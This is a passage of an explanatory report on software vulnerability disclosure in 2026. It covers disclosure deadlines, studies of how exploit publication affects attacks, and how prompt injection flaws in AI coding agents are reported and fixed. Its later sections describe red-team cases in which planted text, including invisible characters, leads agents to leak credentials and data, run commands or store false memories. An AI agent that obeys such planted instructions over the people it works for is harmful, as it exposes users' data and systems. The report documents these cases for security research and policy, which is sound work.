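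Under Project Zero's old 90+30 rule, the details in the middle case would have come out on 20 April, ten days earlier than under the new rule. A vendor that fixes flaws quickly can therefore get a longer quiet period in 2027 than it did before. But from January 2028, Project Zero will publish after 30 days, and a vendor will have to finish its fix before then to give users any time to install it before the details are public. Both calendars also assume that a fix is possible, which isn't true of many flaws in agents.

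A deadline also has to be enforced to work. Anthropic admits that it hasn't yet disclosed some high- and critical-severity flaws it reported to maintainers, even though they are past its own 90-day deadline. It is giving those maintainers another 30 days. Schneier's advice in 2001 was to set a date and stick to it, and a vendor that has seen one deadline pass without disclosure may not take the next one seriously.

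### What vendors fear

Project Zero asked the vendors it reports to most often what they thought. They mainly feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also worried that engineers would fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of worse ones that had no deadline, and that some vendors might stop trying if the deadline was impossible to meet.

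Project Zero answers these fears with its gradual schedule, which partly addresses the first and last but does much less about priorities. If Project Zero gives a company 60 days to fix a moderate flaw and a customer reports a severe one with no deadline, the company still has a reason to fix the moderate one first. Silvanovich hopes that vendors will eventually fix everything quickly, which would make the order matter less, but that may be a long way off. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic's Mythos model found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, according to a ProPublica report that Techdirt republished. A Microsoft manager described the work as "a mad dash", even though the company has far more engineers than most vendors.

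The PHP case shows that the new deadlines could make flaws public before even a careful team has fixed them. The maintainers released their fix 71 days after Calif's report, well within 90 days. A 60-day rule would have made the flaws public on 10 October, and a 30-day rule on 10 September, when most of the world's websites had no patch available. A shorter deadline might have led to a faster fix or a worse one. PHP might also have qualified for an exception, since Anthropic makes allowances for software that is hard to update and Project Zero still grants rare exceptions.

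### Red Hat's case for a human process

Red Hat distributes open-source software to companies and often takes part in embargoes. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed of AI can't replace a process that depends on people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) gives the argument in more detail. After a flaw is found, specialists still have to check that it is real, judge how much it matters in practice, write a fix that works and tell operators what to do. Many organisations have to do this work together, and they will share what they know only if they trust one another.

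The PHP release supports much of this. Close to 100 vendors prepared for the same moment, and one company's decision to move early caused trouble for all the others. But trust also failed there for ordinary reasons: a tip, a video posted by mistake and a disagreement about what counted as an attack. Such failures become more likely as an embargo includes more people.

Red Hat generally favours embargoes of under 30 days, and Project Zero's deadline will be longer than that until 2028. The two organisations differ more over how the date is set, since Red Hat wants the people involved to agree on one and Project Zero wants it fixed in advance. Anthropic's policy falls somewhere between their positions. It sets a standard deadline but allows negotiated exceptions, and a person reviews each finding the deadline covers.

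Automatic deadlines probably work better with a large vendor that might otherwise delay. For software that thousands of other products depend on, people will sometimes have to agree on a different date, because no single vendor can deliver the fix to everyone.

### The work left to maintainers

For volunteers, the number of reports may be a bigger problem than any deadline. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, wrote that it received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and then more than 40 in one month (quoted in Willison, 2026). About three-quarters contained something that needed attention, so he couldn't ignore them. PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and contractors. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that one of them reads every report and tries to reproduce the flaw before the team decides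 anything.

This complaint is older than AI. During a discussion of embargo rules for Linux distributors, Seifried (2012), who worked on Red Hat's security team, warned in *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format* that extra duties for volunteers could harm users more than a few early leaks would.

Anthropic responds by sending guidance with its reports and, where possible, a patch or another way to reduce the risk. It agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a project many findings. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, it plans to bring in an outside coordinator, instead of waiting 30 days as it used to. It also offers some projects free scans and free use of its models. This should save maintainers time, but they still have to check that a supplied patch doesn't break anything, and other people with the same models may send reports without this help.

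Some maintainers have decided that secrecy is part of the burden. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) explains that developers on a small project can't use their public code store or its automatic tests during an embargo, because these would reveal the fix. They also can't ask their usual volunteers to review it, and they have to remember who knows what about each flaw. Large companies have special teams for this work and still make mistakes.

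The makers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have therefore asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, like any other bug, but still to report serious ones privately. Curl gives minor flaws no secrecy, Anthropic gives them more time than serious ones, and Project Zero treats the two alike. Curl's choice makes sense if secrecy takes the same amount of work for every flaw, since that work is hardest to justify when the possible harm is small.

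This brings back full disclosure for minor flaws, but at the request of the people who have to fix them. Bressers wants other projects to do the same. He admits that his predictions are speculation, and that a critical flaw left in a public list for months might help attackers. A developer could also misjudge a flaw as minor and invite someone to publish it, then learn from an attack that it was serious. PHP's developers knew about one of their flaws for two years before anyone showed them how dangerous it was.

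## What publishing an exploit does to attackers and defenders

The makers of curl ask for public reports of minor flaws on the assumption that attackers will gain little from reading them. Researchers have tried to measure such gains since the early 2000s. Most of their studies find that publication makes vendors fix flaws faster but also brings attacks sooner. It is harder to tell whether users end up safer, because that depends on how quickly they install the fixes.

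### Whether vendors hurry

Schneier argued in 2001 that vendors repaired flaws only when researchers published the details. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the site that hosted Bugtraq. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws and to flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed.

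Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched, and the raw curves contradicted the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. This may be because people tend to report the worst flaws privately, and vendors fix those first anyway. Arora and colleagues adjusted for severity, so their estimate is more believable than the raw curves. But researchers choose when to publish, and if some waited until a patch was nearly ready, publicity would look more effective than it was.

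### Counting attacks

Even if publishing an exploit speeds up patching, it could do more harm than good if it also leads to many more attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure*, began with a simple model in which an attacker launches *k* attacks at random. If a fraction *n* of users have the flaw and a fraction *θ* of those have patched it, the attacker can expect *k* × *n* × (1 − *θ*) successes, and attacks only if these are worth more than the cost of getting and using an exploit. Publication tells more attackers about the flaw and lowers that cost, but it also leads some users to protect themselves. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

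They therefore counted attacks on 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They searched nine weeks of traffic, recorded between November 2002 and December 2003, for attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws. Some flaws became public or received a patch during the study, so the researchers could compare attacks before and after, using still-secret flaws as a control group. In the simplest comparison, publishing a flaw increased attacks by 0.74 a day, and releasing a patch for an already public flaw reduced them by 0.48 a day.

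The increase in attacks after publication is the more reliable finding because it appeared with every method, while the effect of a patch changed direction between methods. In one regression, patching a public flaw increased attacks by 0.17 a day. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, which is very little data for such fine distinctions. Honeypots also record attempts rather than losses, and an attempt against a patched computer usually does no harm.

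In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra analysed alerts from 960 clients of a US security firm. Immediate disclosure led to earlier attacks that reached slightly more of the clients, but it slightly reduced the total number of attacks.

Mitra and Ransbotham's 2015 paper, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compares full disclosure with limited disclosure. It uses data from 2.4 billion alerts at 960 firms, according to their summary in the LSE Business Review. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws began and ended sooner, but the total number of attacks was about the same under both policies. Mitra and Ransbotham think attackers gave up earlier because defenders had put countermeasures in place earlier.

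This is plausible, but alerts show only when attackers stopped, not why, and some may have moved on because a newer flaw looked more promising. The two papers also appear to draw on the same clients, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a class summary by Siddharth Bhattacharya.

One of the 2015 results was that full disclosure had a larger effect when defenders had many new flaws to deal with at once. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, reports in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) that the number of newly published flaws grew by 45% in six months. Defenders now have few quiet periods, which makes the 2015 result more relevant if attackers still take advantage of heavy workloads.

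### When the exploit comes before the patch

The studies of attacks mostly treat publication as a single event, but a report published with a patch is quite different from an exploit published without one. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) examines both situations by comparing the spread of attacks and fixes across hundreds of organisations, using 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had exploited. Attackers were ahead for about 9 of the 15 months studied, and for 12 of the 15 when exploit code came out before the patch.

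Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction v7* is more optimistic, finding that defenders lead most of the time as long as the patch comes first. The two volumes seem to disagree about who is usually ahead, but both find that an exploit without a patch favours attackers. Publication may not cause all of that advantage, because code often appears early when attackers are already using the flaw, and such flaws would probably have caused more trouble anyway.

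*Responsible Exposure* (2020), from Cyentia's research partner Kenna Security, puts the attackers' average advantage at 47 days when an exploit predates the patch. It also reports that these early exploits did not make companies hurry to fix the problem. This finding supports Culp, who denied in 2001 that exploits frighten users into protecting themselves, although the evidence also supports Schneier's view of vendors.

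### Attacks that nobody knew about

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only from attackers who don't already know about it. A zero-day attack uses a flaw before it becomes public, and such attacks are hard to study because defenders don't know what to look for. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, looked for them afterwards in records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They started with publicly known flaws, identified the malware that exploited each one, and searched about four years of download records for the first appearance of those files. If a file had appeared before the flaw became public, they counted it as a zero-day attack.

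Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Fifteen of the 18 flaws were used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, the number of malware variants that used the flaws rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day, which Bilge and Dumitras describe as an increase of up to 100,000-fold.

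For ten months, then, secrecy had not protected the people under attack, and no vendor could fix a flaw it hadn't heard of. Disclosure made a fix possible but also let many more attackers exploit the flaw. It hurt exploit sellers too. Bilge and Dumitras note that buyers sometimes paid in instalments, with each payment due only if the flaw was still unpatched.

The 100,000-fold figure has two limitations. A criminal can repackage one exploit thousands of times, so the number of variants is a poor guide to the number of victims, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole rise. They also didn't separate flaws published without a patch from those published with one, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of full disclosure.

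The study's dating may be wrong in at least one case. According to the study, Conficker, a worm that infected about 370,000 of the computers in it, spread for more than two months before the flaw it used became public. Other accounts date the worm to November 2008, a month after Microsoft published the flaw and a patch.

### How fast attackers move now

Few flaws used to get a public exploit. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) checked 75,807 flaws from a six-year period against two common collections of exploits and found exploits for only 3,164. For those, the median delay was two days, but the mean was 91 because some exploits came out very late.

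VulnCheck (2026) counted exploits for 10,480 flaws in 2025 alone. The two counts aren't directly comparable. Much of the recent growth comes from AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work or is misleading, so the number of published exploits has become a poorer measure of what attackers can use.

Attacks are a better measure. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers the 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025, and the half-year report covers another 495.

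| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day the flaw was published | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The median delay fell from 120 days to 80. The 1-to-31-day group, where publication is most likely to have helped attackers, had almost as many flaws in six months as in all of 2025. But VulnCheck considers early exploitation steady overall. Of the flaws published in the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 within a month, close to VulnCheck's figures for 2024 and 2025.

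Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, meaning that attackers start on average a week before the patch comes out. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024. Google's estimate is compatible with VulnCheck's 80 days because Google measures from the patch and VulnCheck from publication of the flaw, and because a few very early attacks can lower a mean without affecting a median much.

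A negative average doesn't prove that publication is dangerous, because attackers who strike before a flaw is public can't have learned of it from the publication. Many criminals also write their own exploits instead of relying on published ones. About a third of the flaws that ransomware gangs used in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, according to VulnCheck.

Publication can still bring in more attackers. Help Net Security describes flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups exploited before the July 2025 patches and three more exploited afterwards. Bilge and Dumitras saw the same pattern on a larger scale.

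Security companies also report different trends because they count differently. Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly disclosed, high-severity flaws that were exploited rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. Rapid7 counts a much smaller and more serious set of flaws than VulnCheck does, and both companies sell protection against exploitation.

### What AI has overtaken

AI has made older estimates of how long attackers take to exploit a published flaw obsolete. In Arora, Nandkumar and Telang's data, the first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, and 16 days after one was published with a patch. They thought the patch had helped attackers build their tools. Today an AI agent can write some exploits in under a minute, as Madhavapeddy's did, and Project Zero assumes that attackers can turn a patch into an exploit almost at once. Householder and colleagues'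 finding that only about 4% of flaws got a public exploit within a year is also out of date, because it partly reflected how much skilled work it used to take to write an exploit.

This weakens a compromise that Culp favoured, in which researchers describe a flaw but withhold the exploit. The compromise protected users because most readers couldn't turn the description into working code. GPT-6 Astra can now write working exploits for many of the flaws in ExploitGym when given an input that triggers each one. Publishing the exploit now gives less extra help to anyone who has a capable model without safeguards.

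Other findings have held up better because they depend on people installing patches. Tenable (2026) reports that organisations are taking longer to patch flaws that attackers are known to use. Nearly a third of VulnCheck's cases from early 2026 involved flaws that had been public for more than a year, so it hardly matters whether an exploit for them took 40 days or one minute to write.

AI also hadn't caused a surge of attacks by the middle of 2026. VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for other flaws. VulnCheck concludes that the danger has been overhyped, which was a fair reading of the evidence in June. But the figures predate GPT-6 Astra and the PHP flaws, and attackers often take months to use a flaw.

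### Metasploit

Metasploit is the best-known tool that packages exploits for others to use. The security researcher HD Moore released it in 2003, and Rapid7 has owned it since 2009. The main version is free. Each exploit is a module written for a particular flaw. A user can pick a module, enter the target's address and choose what to run there if the attack works, all without understanding the flaw.

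Professional testers use Metasploit to show clients that a flaw can do real damage, and administrators can use it to check whether a patch has worked. Students can learn it through a free OffSec course and practice on a matching target called Metasploitable. Unlike most flaws in practice agents, the flaws that Metasploit's modules exploit exist in real products, so a student can use the same modules on unpatched machines running those products.

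Criminals have used published attack tools such as Metasploit. McAfee reported in January 2009 that the Conficker worm contained code taken from Metasploit. In 2020 the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers that controlled malware or attack tools, and about a tenth of them ran Metasploit. Some of those may have belonged to legitimate testers, since the software looks the same whoever runs it.

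These cases show that criminals use Metasploit, but not how many attacks it made possible. The programmers who wrote Conficker were skilled and could probably have written the borrowed part themselves. Less skilled attackers had more to gain. Measuring the effect would require comparing flaws that have a Metasploit module with similar flaws that don't. Even that comparison might mislead, because people tend to write modules for flaws that attackers already find useful.

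Criminal use of a tool can also fall, as it did with Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for the same professional testers. It appeared in more than a quarter of the investigations Google's staff carried out in 2021 but only 2% in 2025, Help Net Security reports. Police had shut down hundreds of servers with unlicensed copies in 2024, and defenders had become good at detecting it. But attackers may have switched to other tools, so the drop might not mean there were fewer victims.

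Metasploit's maintainers could refuse to include a dangerous exploit, but this would achieve less than it once did. By January 2021, exploit code was already moving from specialist collections such as Metasploit to GitHub. *Is GitHub a Source for Exploits*, a Kenna podcast hosted by Mellinger (2021), discusses this shift. Metasploit still offers code that people have tested, which is probably worth more to testers and criminals than it was in 2003 because so many broken exploits are in circulation.

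### When publication helps defence more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe try to explain why the balance differs between fields. They wrote about AI research a year after OpenAI initially held back its GPT-2 text generator for fear of misuse. AI researchers had borrowed many of their ideas about publication from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but argue that nobody should assume the same of AI research.

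Publishing an exploit adds little to the danger if attackers would have acquired the knowledge anyway. The danger also depends on whether attackers can understand and apply what they read. A theoretical paper on a difficult attack may be useless to most criminals, while a Metasploit module can be used with almost no understanding.

Publication helps defenders if it brings in more people to look for a solution, but it helps less if the vendor already has enough engineers working on the problem. An effective solution also has to exist and reach the people who need it. A browser that updates itself can protect most of its users within days, whereas a lock has to be replaced, as Hobbs's customers discovered.

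The PHP flaws of October 2026 show how these considerations can conflict. Attackers might well have found the flaws anyway, and a fix existed. Both points favoured publishing once the fix was ready. But many systems were unlikely ever to receive it, so some of the benefit of publishing would be lost.

Shevlane and Dafoe's account is a good guide to what a researcher should find out before publishing. However, it doesn't weight the questions it raises, so two people can agree on every answer and still disagree about whether to publish. Some of the answers have also changed since 2020. AI agents have made it easier for attackers to apply what they read and have greatly increased the hours defenders can put into searching for solutions, but they have done much less to get those solutions onto other people's computers.

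### An illustration with invented numbers

A rough calculation shows why the spread of the fix matters so much. Suppose that:

expected harm = attackers able to use a technique × share of targets unprotected × loss per success

In a made-up example, before publication ten attackers can use the technique and 80% of targets are unprotected. Publication raises the number of attackers to 40.

| | Attackers | Unprotected share | Product before loss |
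|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| After publication, with a fix that most targets adopt | 40 | 0.1 | 4 |
| After publication, with a weak or little-used fix | 40 | 0.6 | 24 |

Publication halves the harm if most targets adopt a good fix and triples it if they don't. Changing the loss per successful attack scales the harm in every row equally, so it doesn't affect which row is largest. With four times as many attackers, publication reduces harm only if the unprotected share falls below a quarter of its old value, which here means below 0.2. Attacks on AI agents may often resemble the last row, because fixes for them tend to be partial.

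The table also leaves out how long users take to install the fix. Until anyone installs it, 40 attackers face targets that are still 80% unprotected, and the product is 32. Suppose the product is 32 each month until everyone updates at once, and 4 each month after that. Over a year, the total without publication is 12 × 8, or 96. With publication, it is 76 if the update takes one month, 104 if it takes two and 132 if it takes three. Even with the good fix, publication lowers the year's total only if everyone updates in less than two months.

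In practice, even without publication, the number of attackers might rise as more people found the technique, and the vendor might release a fix. A fair comparison would therefore let the numbers of attackers and vulnerable targets change whether or not the exploit is published. Attackers also differ in how many targets they attack. A government spy may attack a dozen carefully chosen targets, while a criminal with an automated tool may attack a million. Some attackers will give up when too few targets are left to be worth the effort, as Arora, Nandkumar and Telang's model allows.

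The loss per successful attack is also unlikely to stay the same. Attackers who arrive after publication may want quick money rather than the secrets earlier attackers wanted. The losses may also fall on different people, since Mitra and Ransbotham warn that poorer and less sophisticated users may bear more of the harm from disclosure. These users are often the last to install a fix, so they can end up worse off even if total losses fall.

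The formula also leaves out what people learn from a published exploit. A developer who studies one may avoid the same mistake in a future product, which is much of what a course on attacking agents is supposed to achieve.

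## Why flaws in agents fit disclosure rules badly

Disclosure deadlines suit the many flaws in AI agents that vendors can fix like any other bug, but they fit prompt injection badly because it has no complete fix. Vendors and researchers also disagree about whether prompt injection reports count as security reports.

### What a deadline can achieve

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a conventional software bug: it built commands using the name of a code branch, which an attacker could control, without checking the name properly. The security company BeyondTrust showed that this could expose a developer's GitHub login token, according to Expert Insights' *AI Coding Agents Can Be Tricked Into Leaking Your GitHub Tokens* (2026). An article on longform.social says that OpenAI tightened the check before BeyondTrust published, and that there was no evidence anyone had used the flaw.

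Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, could run a harmful command that the developer hadn't noticed because it lacked a proper approval step. ITPro's *A flaw in Google’s new Gemini CLI tool* reports that version 0.1.14 shows each command and asks for explicit approval of anything suspicious. In another case, Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic had isolated the Claude Code tool that runs commands but not the one that reads files, which left secret keys exposed. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in version 2.1.128. An attacker might still mislead the model but could no longer get the keys this way.

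Deadlines work well for all three bugs, because each has a fix that users can install.

Disclosure rules are harder to apply when an attack uses a feature that works as intended. The Hacker News (2025) described more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools, in which planted text led an agent to leak data or run commands through the program's legitimate features. The coding agent Devin had unrestricted internet access by default, which let it fetch software but could also let an attacker send out stolen data. Its maker, Cognition, could limit the agent to a list of approved sites, but some customers' work would then fail. A disclosure deadline can force a vendor to decide whether to restrict such a feature and to tell users what it decided, but the vendor may still keep the feature.

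Google's Gemini models had a flaw that was partly fixable. In February 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that they could follow instructions written in characters invisible to people, and Google accepted this as a valid bug. By August 2025 Google hadn't fixed it in the models or in the service developers use to reach them, according to *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. Newer models followed the hidden text more reliably, and products built on Gemini inherited the problem. OpenAI filtered out such characters, according to heise online's *39C3*, so a deadline could reasonably have required Google to do the same. But the filter wouldn't have stopped the same instructions in visible letters.

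| Flaw | Possible repair | What a deadline can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A tool doesn't check its input | Check the input | A fix that users can install |
| An approval step is missing | Ask the user before acting | The same, with some loss of convenience |
| A useful feature can leak data | Restrict the feature | A decision by the vendor and a warning to users |
| The model follows planted instructions | Training, filters and narrower permissions | A lower success rate or less damage, but no complete fix |

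It can also be unclear whether a vendor has met a deadline. The security company Tenable (2025) reported a flaw that could reveal a user's saved personal details through Gemini, and Google withdrew the vulnerable version of the model. Tenable (2026) describes a later case in which Google's remedy was an on-screen warning. A warning may be the best a company can do quickly, but it doesn't protect a user who overlooks it. A vendor may also make an attack succeed less often without stopping it entirely, and disclosure policies don't set a success rate that would count as a fix.

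### Where defences stand in 2026

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that stronger attacks had defeated many of the defences researchers had proposed. Models have become much harder to mislead since then, although every model tested in a public competition was still vulnerable. In June 2026, Willison described how about 2,000 people had tried and failed to get secrets out of an email assistant. The assistant used Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models.

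Two months later, researchers showed how to take over Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's coding agents as the companies had set them up in their own GitHub projects. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the attacks could steal login credentials and tamper with software that other people would install. Customers who used similar default settings could be vulnerable too.

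These results are compatible because a model may refuse nearly every hostile email, yet an attacker can still gain a great deal from one success against an automated agent with too many permissions. Willison concluded in August that he wanted to find a practical way to run agents without the data or tools that could do harm. Deadlines can help most with permissions, because a company can ship safer defaults by a certain date.

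### What vendors' policies accept

Before a deadline can start, a researcher needs somewhere to send the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting rules of 264 AI vendors from the research firm Gartner's product lists. They searched company websites, the files in which websites list a security contact, and bug bounty platforms, which host programmes that pay people for reporting valid flaws. They collected policies or contact details for 168 vendors and found no way to report a flaw to the other 96, or 36%.

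Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant passages into 422 pieces and labelled each by subject. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 randomly chosen pieces. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One researcher then labelled the rest.

| Type of report | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
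|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Ten of the 14 vendors that took a position on prompt injection in their policies accepted it (71%), but those ten are less than 4% of the sample. Most vendors said nothing either way, which doesn't mean they would refuse a report. The coding tool Cursor, for example, had no AI rules in its policy, but its developers had fixed at least one flaw that involved prompt injection. The figures date from 2025, when vendors were revising their policies quickly, so some policies have probably changed since.

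Vendors that accept reports of AI flaws usually take them at least as seriously as reports of other flaws. Of the 33 bug bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

How a researcher describes a flaw may matter as much as the flaw itself. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, while most policies that mentioned jailbreaking did not accept reports of it. A researcher who shows that a stranger's email can expose a customer's files is therefore more likely to have the report accepted than one who shows only that a model followed the wrong instructions. This seems reasonable, because the vendor can see from the first report what harm to prevent.

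### Why vendors put some reports outside security

The most common reason for excluding an AI flaw, which eight vendors gave, was that researchers couldn't show enough security impact. Seven said the behaviour was expected, five said such problems were hard to reproduce, and two said they couldn't patch them. OpenAI, for example, argued that problems in a model are not separate flaws it can fix directly and often need substantial research. GitHub accepted some low risks as "a security/usability trade-off".

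Google gave two reasons for excluding jailbreaks: they affect only the user's own session, and preventing all of them may be impossible. The first reason holds when someone gets a chatbot to write something rude, but not when a stranger's email misdirects a user's agent. The second doesn't justify ignoring reports, because Google can limit the damage even from attacks it can't prevent.

Some vendors that exclude these problems from their bug bounties still want to hear about them. Piao and colleagues found eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, that offered another reporting channel without a reward. Google had a separate programme that paid for reports of "abuse" risks. It classified Tenable's 2025 report as an abuse risk and paid a bounty six days after receiving it. A different label can simply mean that the report goes to people better able to deal with it.

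Other vendors say the customer is responsible. Rehberger reported that a web page could get Claude to install malware on a computer it was operating. Anthropic closed the report because its disclaimer already covered the risk, according to the slides from his conference talk, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025). A clear warning is fair to a developer testing an experimental product, but it does much less for someone who uses a finished product and never reads the documentation.

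Cursor made a weaker version of this argument about an ordinary bug, which attackers could exploit without misleading a language model. The security company Mindgard reported in December 2025 that just opening a project folder in Cursor could run a harmful program stored in that folder. Mindgard published the details more than six months later, when the flaw was still unfixed. According to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Cursor responded in detail only after publication, saying that customers must judge the risk of every project they open. Cursor accepted that it should have told Mindgard of its decision directly.

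This is largely the account of Mindgard, which sells AI security services. Still, Mindgard is right that people often open an unfamiliar project to find out whether it is safe. Other software makers had already fixed the same type of bug. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, Cursor's security chief blamed a failure in an automated reporting system, so part of the delay had nothing to do with principle.

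### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, Rehberger tested the effect of publicity on a larger scale by publishing about one report a day on flaws in AI agents, most of them coding agents. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) says one purpose was to push unresponsive vendors to act by drawing attention to them. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts and names 15 products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google Jules and Amazon Q Developer. Depending on the product, the flaws could let an attacker leak private data, run commands on a developer's computer or leave false instructions in an agent's memory.

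Rehberger had told the vendors privately first. Some fixed their flaws in less than two weeks, while others had done nothing visible after three to five months.

| Product | Reported in 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26 May | Fixed after 11 days |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 July | Fixed after 12 days |
| Google Jules | 26 May | No fix that Rehberger could see after 81 days |
| Cline | 29 May | Unfixed after about 90 days |
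| Devin | 6 April | Questions about a fix unanswered after about 120 days |
| OpenHands | 13 March | Acknowledged, but later questions unanswered after 150 days |

Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw on 12 August, the day Rehberger published it, and the maker of the coding agent Amp also fixed the flaws he reported. By December, vendors had fixed many of the flaws. Rehberger said that attackers couldn't get around the fixes just by rewording the text, heise online reports. That is consistent with vendors changing what the agents could do without approval instead of filtering particular phrases. He also said that prompt injection still had no dependable fix.

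Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, thought vendors had mostly left flaws unfixed when a fix would make the product much less useful. He called some of the products "insecure as designed". That explanation is plausible for Devin, which needs broad access to do its work, but not for Cline. Cline could leak data by loading images from untrusted websites, and Rehberger suggested blocking those images or asking the user first. According to Embrace The Red's *Cline*, nobody seemed to be reading the project's private security reports. After 35 days Rehberger opened a public ticket to point this out, and someone closed it the same day without discussing a fix. Cline now has a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* page, though the page doesn't show whether Rehberger's campaign prompted it.

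Rehberger left out the core of the Cline attack because the flaw was still unpatched. But his post on OpenHands included working attack text, even though he had received no reply about a fix.

The campaign is weak evidence that publicity makes vendors act. Anthropic and Amazon had finished the fixes in the table before August. They may have hurried because they expected Rehberger to publish, or they may handle every serious report that quickly. He had no comparison group of similar flaws that he kept private.

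In at least one case, publicizing flaws did not keep them out of a later product. Later in 2025, Google released Antigravity, a programming tool based on code licensed from the makers of Windsurf. Rehberger found that it had several of the flaws he had reported to Windsurf in May and written about in August. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, he called them relatively simple to fix. Google began listing the problems publicly after researchers reported them again, and said it was working on fixes.

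Another case that autumn better supports disclosing flaws publicly. In October, Rehberger told Anthropic that an attacker could use planted instructions to make Claude send a user's data to the attacker's account. Anthropic closed the report because it considered the flaw a matter of model safety rather than security. After Rehberger made the flaw public, the company told him that flaws of this kind were in scope, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic may simply have corrected a mistake, and a private appeal might also have worked, but Rehberger had no independent body to appeal to.

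### Proposed changes to the rules

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, which would extend coordinated disclosure beyond security to problems such as bias, misuse and invalid results. An independent panel would settle disputes between researchers and vendors. This could have helped in the Claude case, because Rehberger and Anthropic agreed on what happened but not on what to call it. But a panel couldn't make an unreliable model reliable, and it would need enough experts to keep up with the reports.

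Longpre and colleagues have called for a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a way to pass each report to every company it affects. A researcher who finds that a hostile email can mislead an assistant may not know which company's model the assistant uses. The assistant's maker could limit what the assistant does with email, while the model's developer could train the model to resist the attack. Other companies that use the same model may also need to know. Piao and colleagues similarly recommend that companies which build on someone else's model either forward reports or say where to send them.

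Google's Antigravity inherited flaws that Rehberger had already reported to another company. In April 2026, one planted instruction worked against agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, according to OODA Loop. VibecodeHQ reports that all three companies paid the researcher, Aonan Guan, but none published an advisory or gave the flaw a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Customers could easily have missed the problem, and so could companies with similar agents.

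But wider reporting makes secrecy harder, as the PHP leak showed. With one deadline for everyone, a company that can fix its agent in a week may have to wait for another that needs three months. For prompt injection, it would make more sense to give companies different tasks that they could complete without claiming to have solved the problem. For example, the assistant's maker might have 30 days to restrict a dangerous permission, while the model's developer might have 90 days to publish a new attack success rate.

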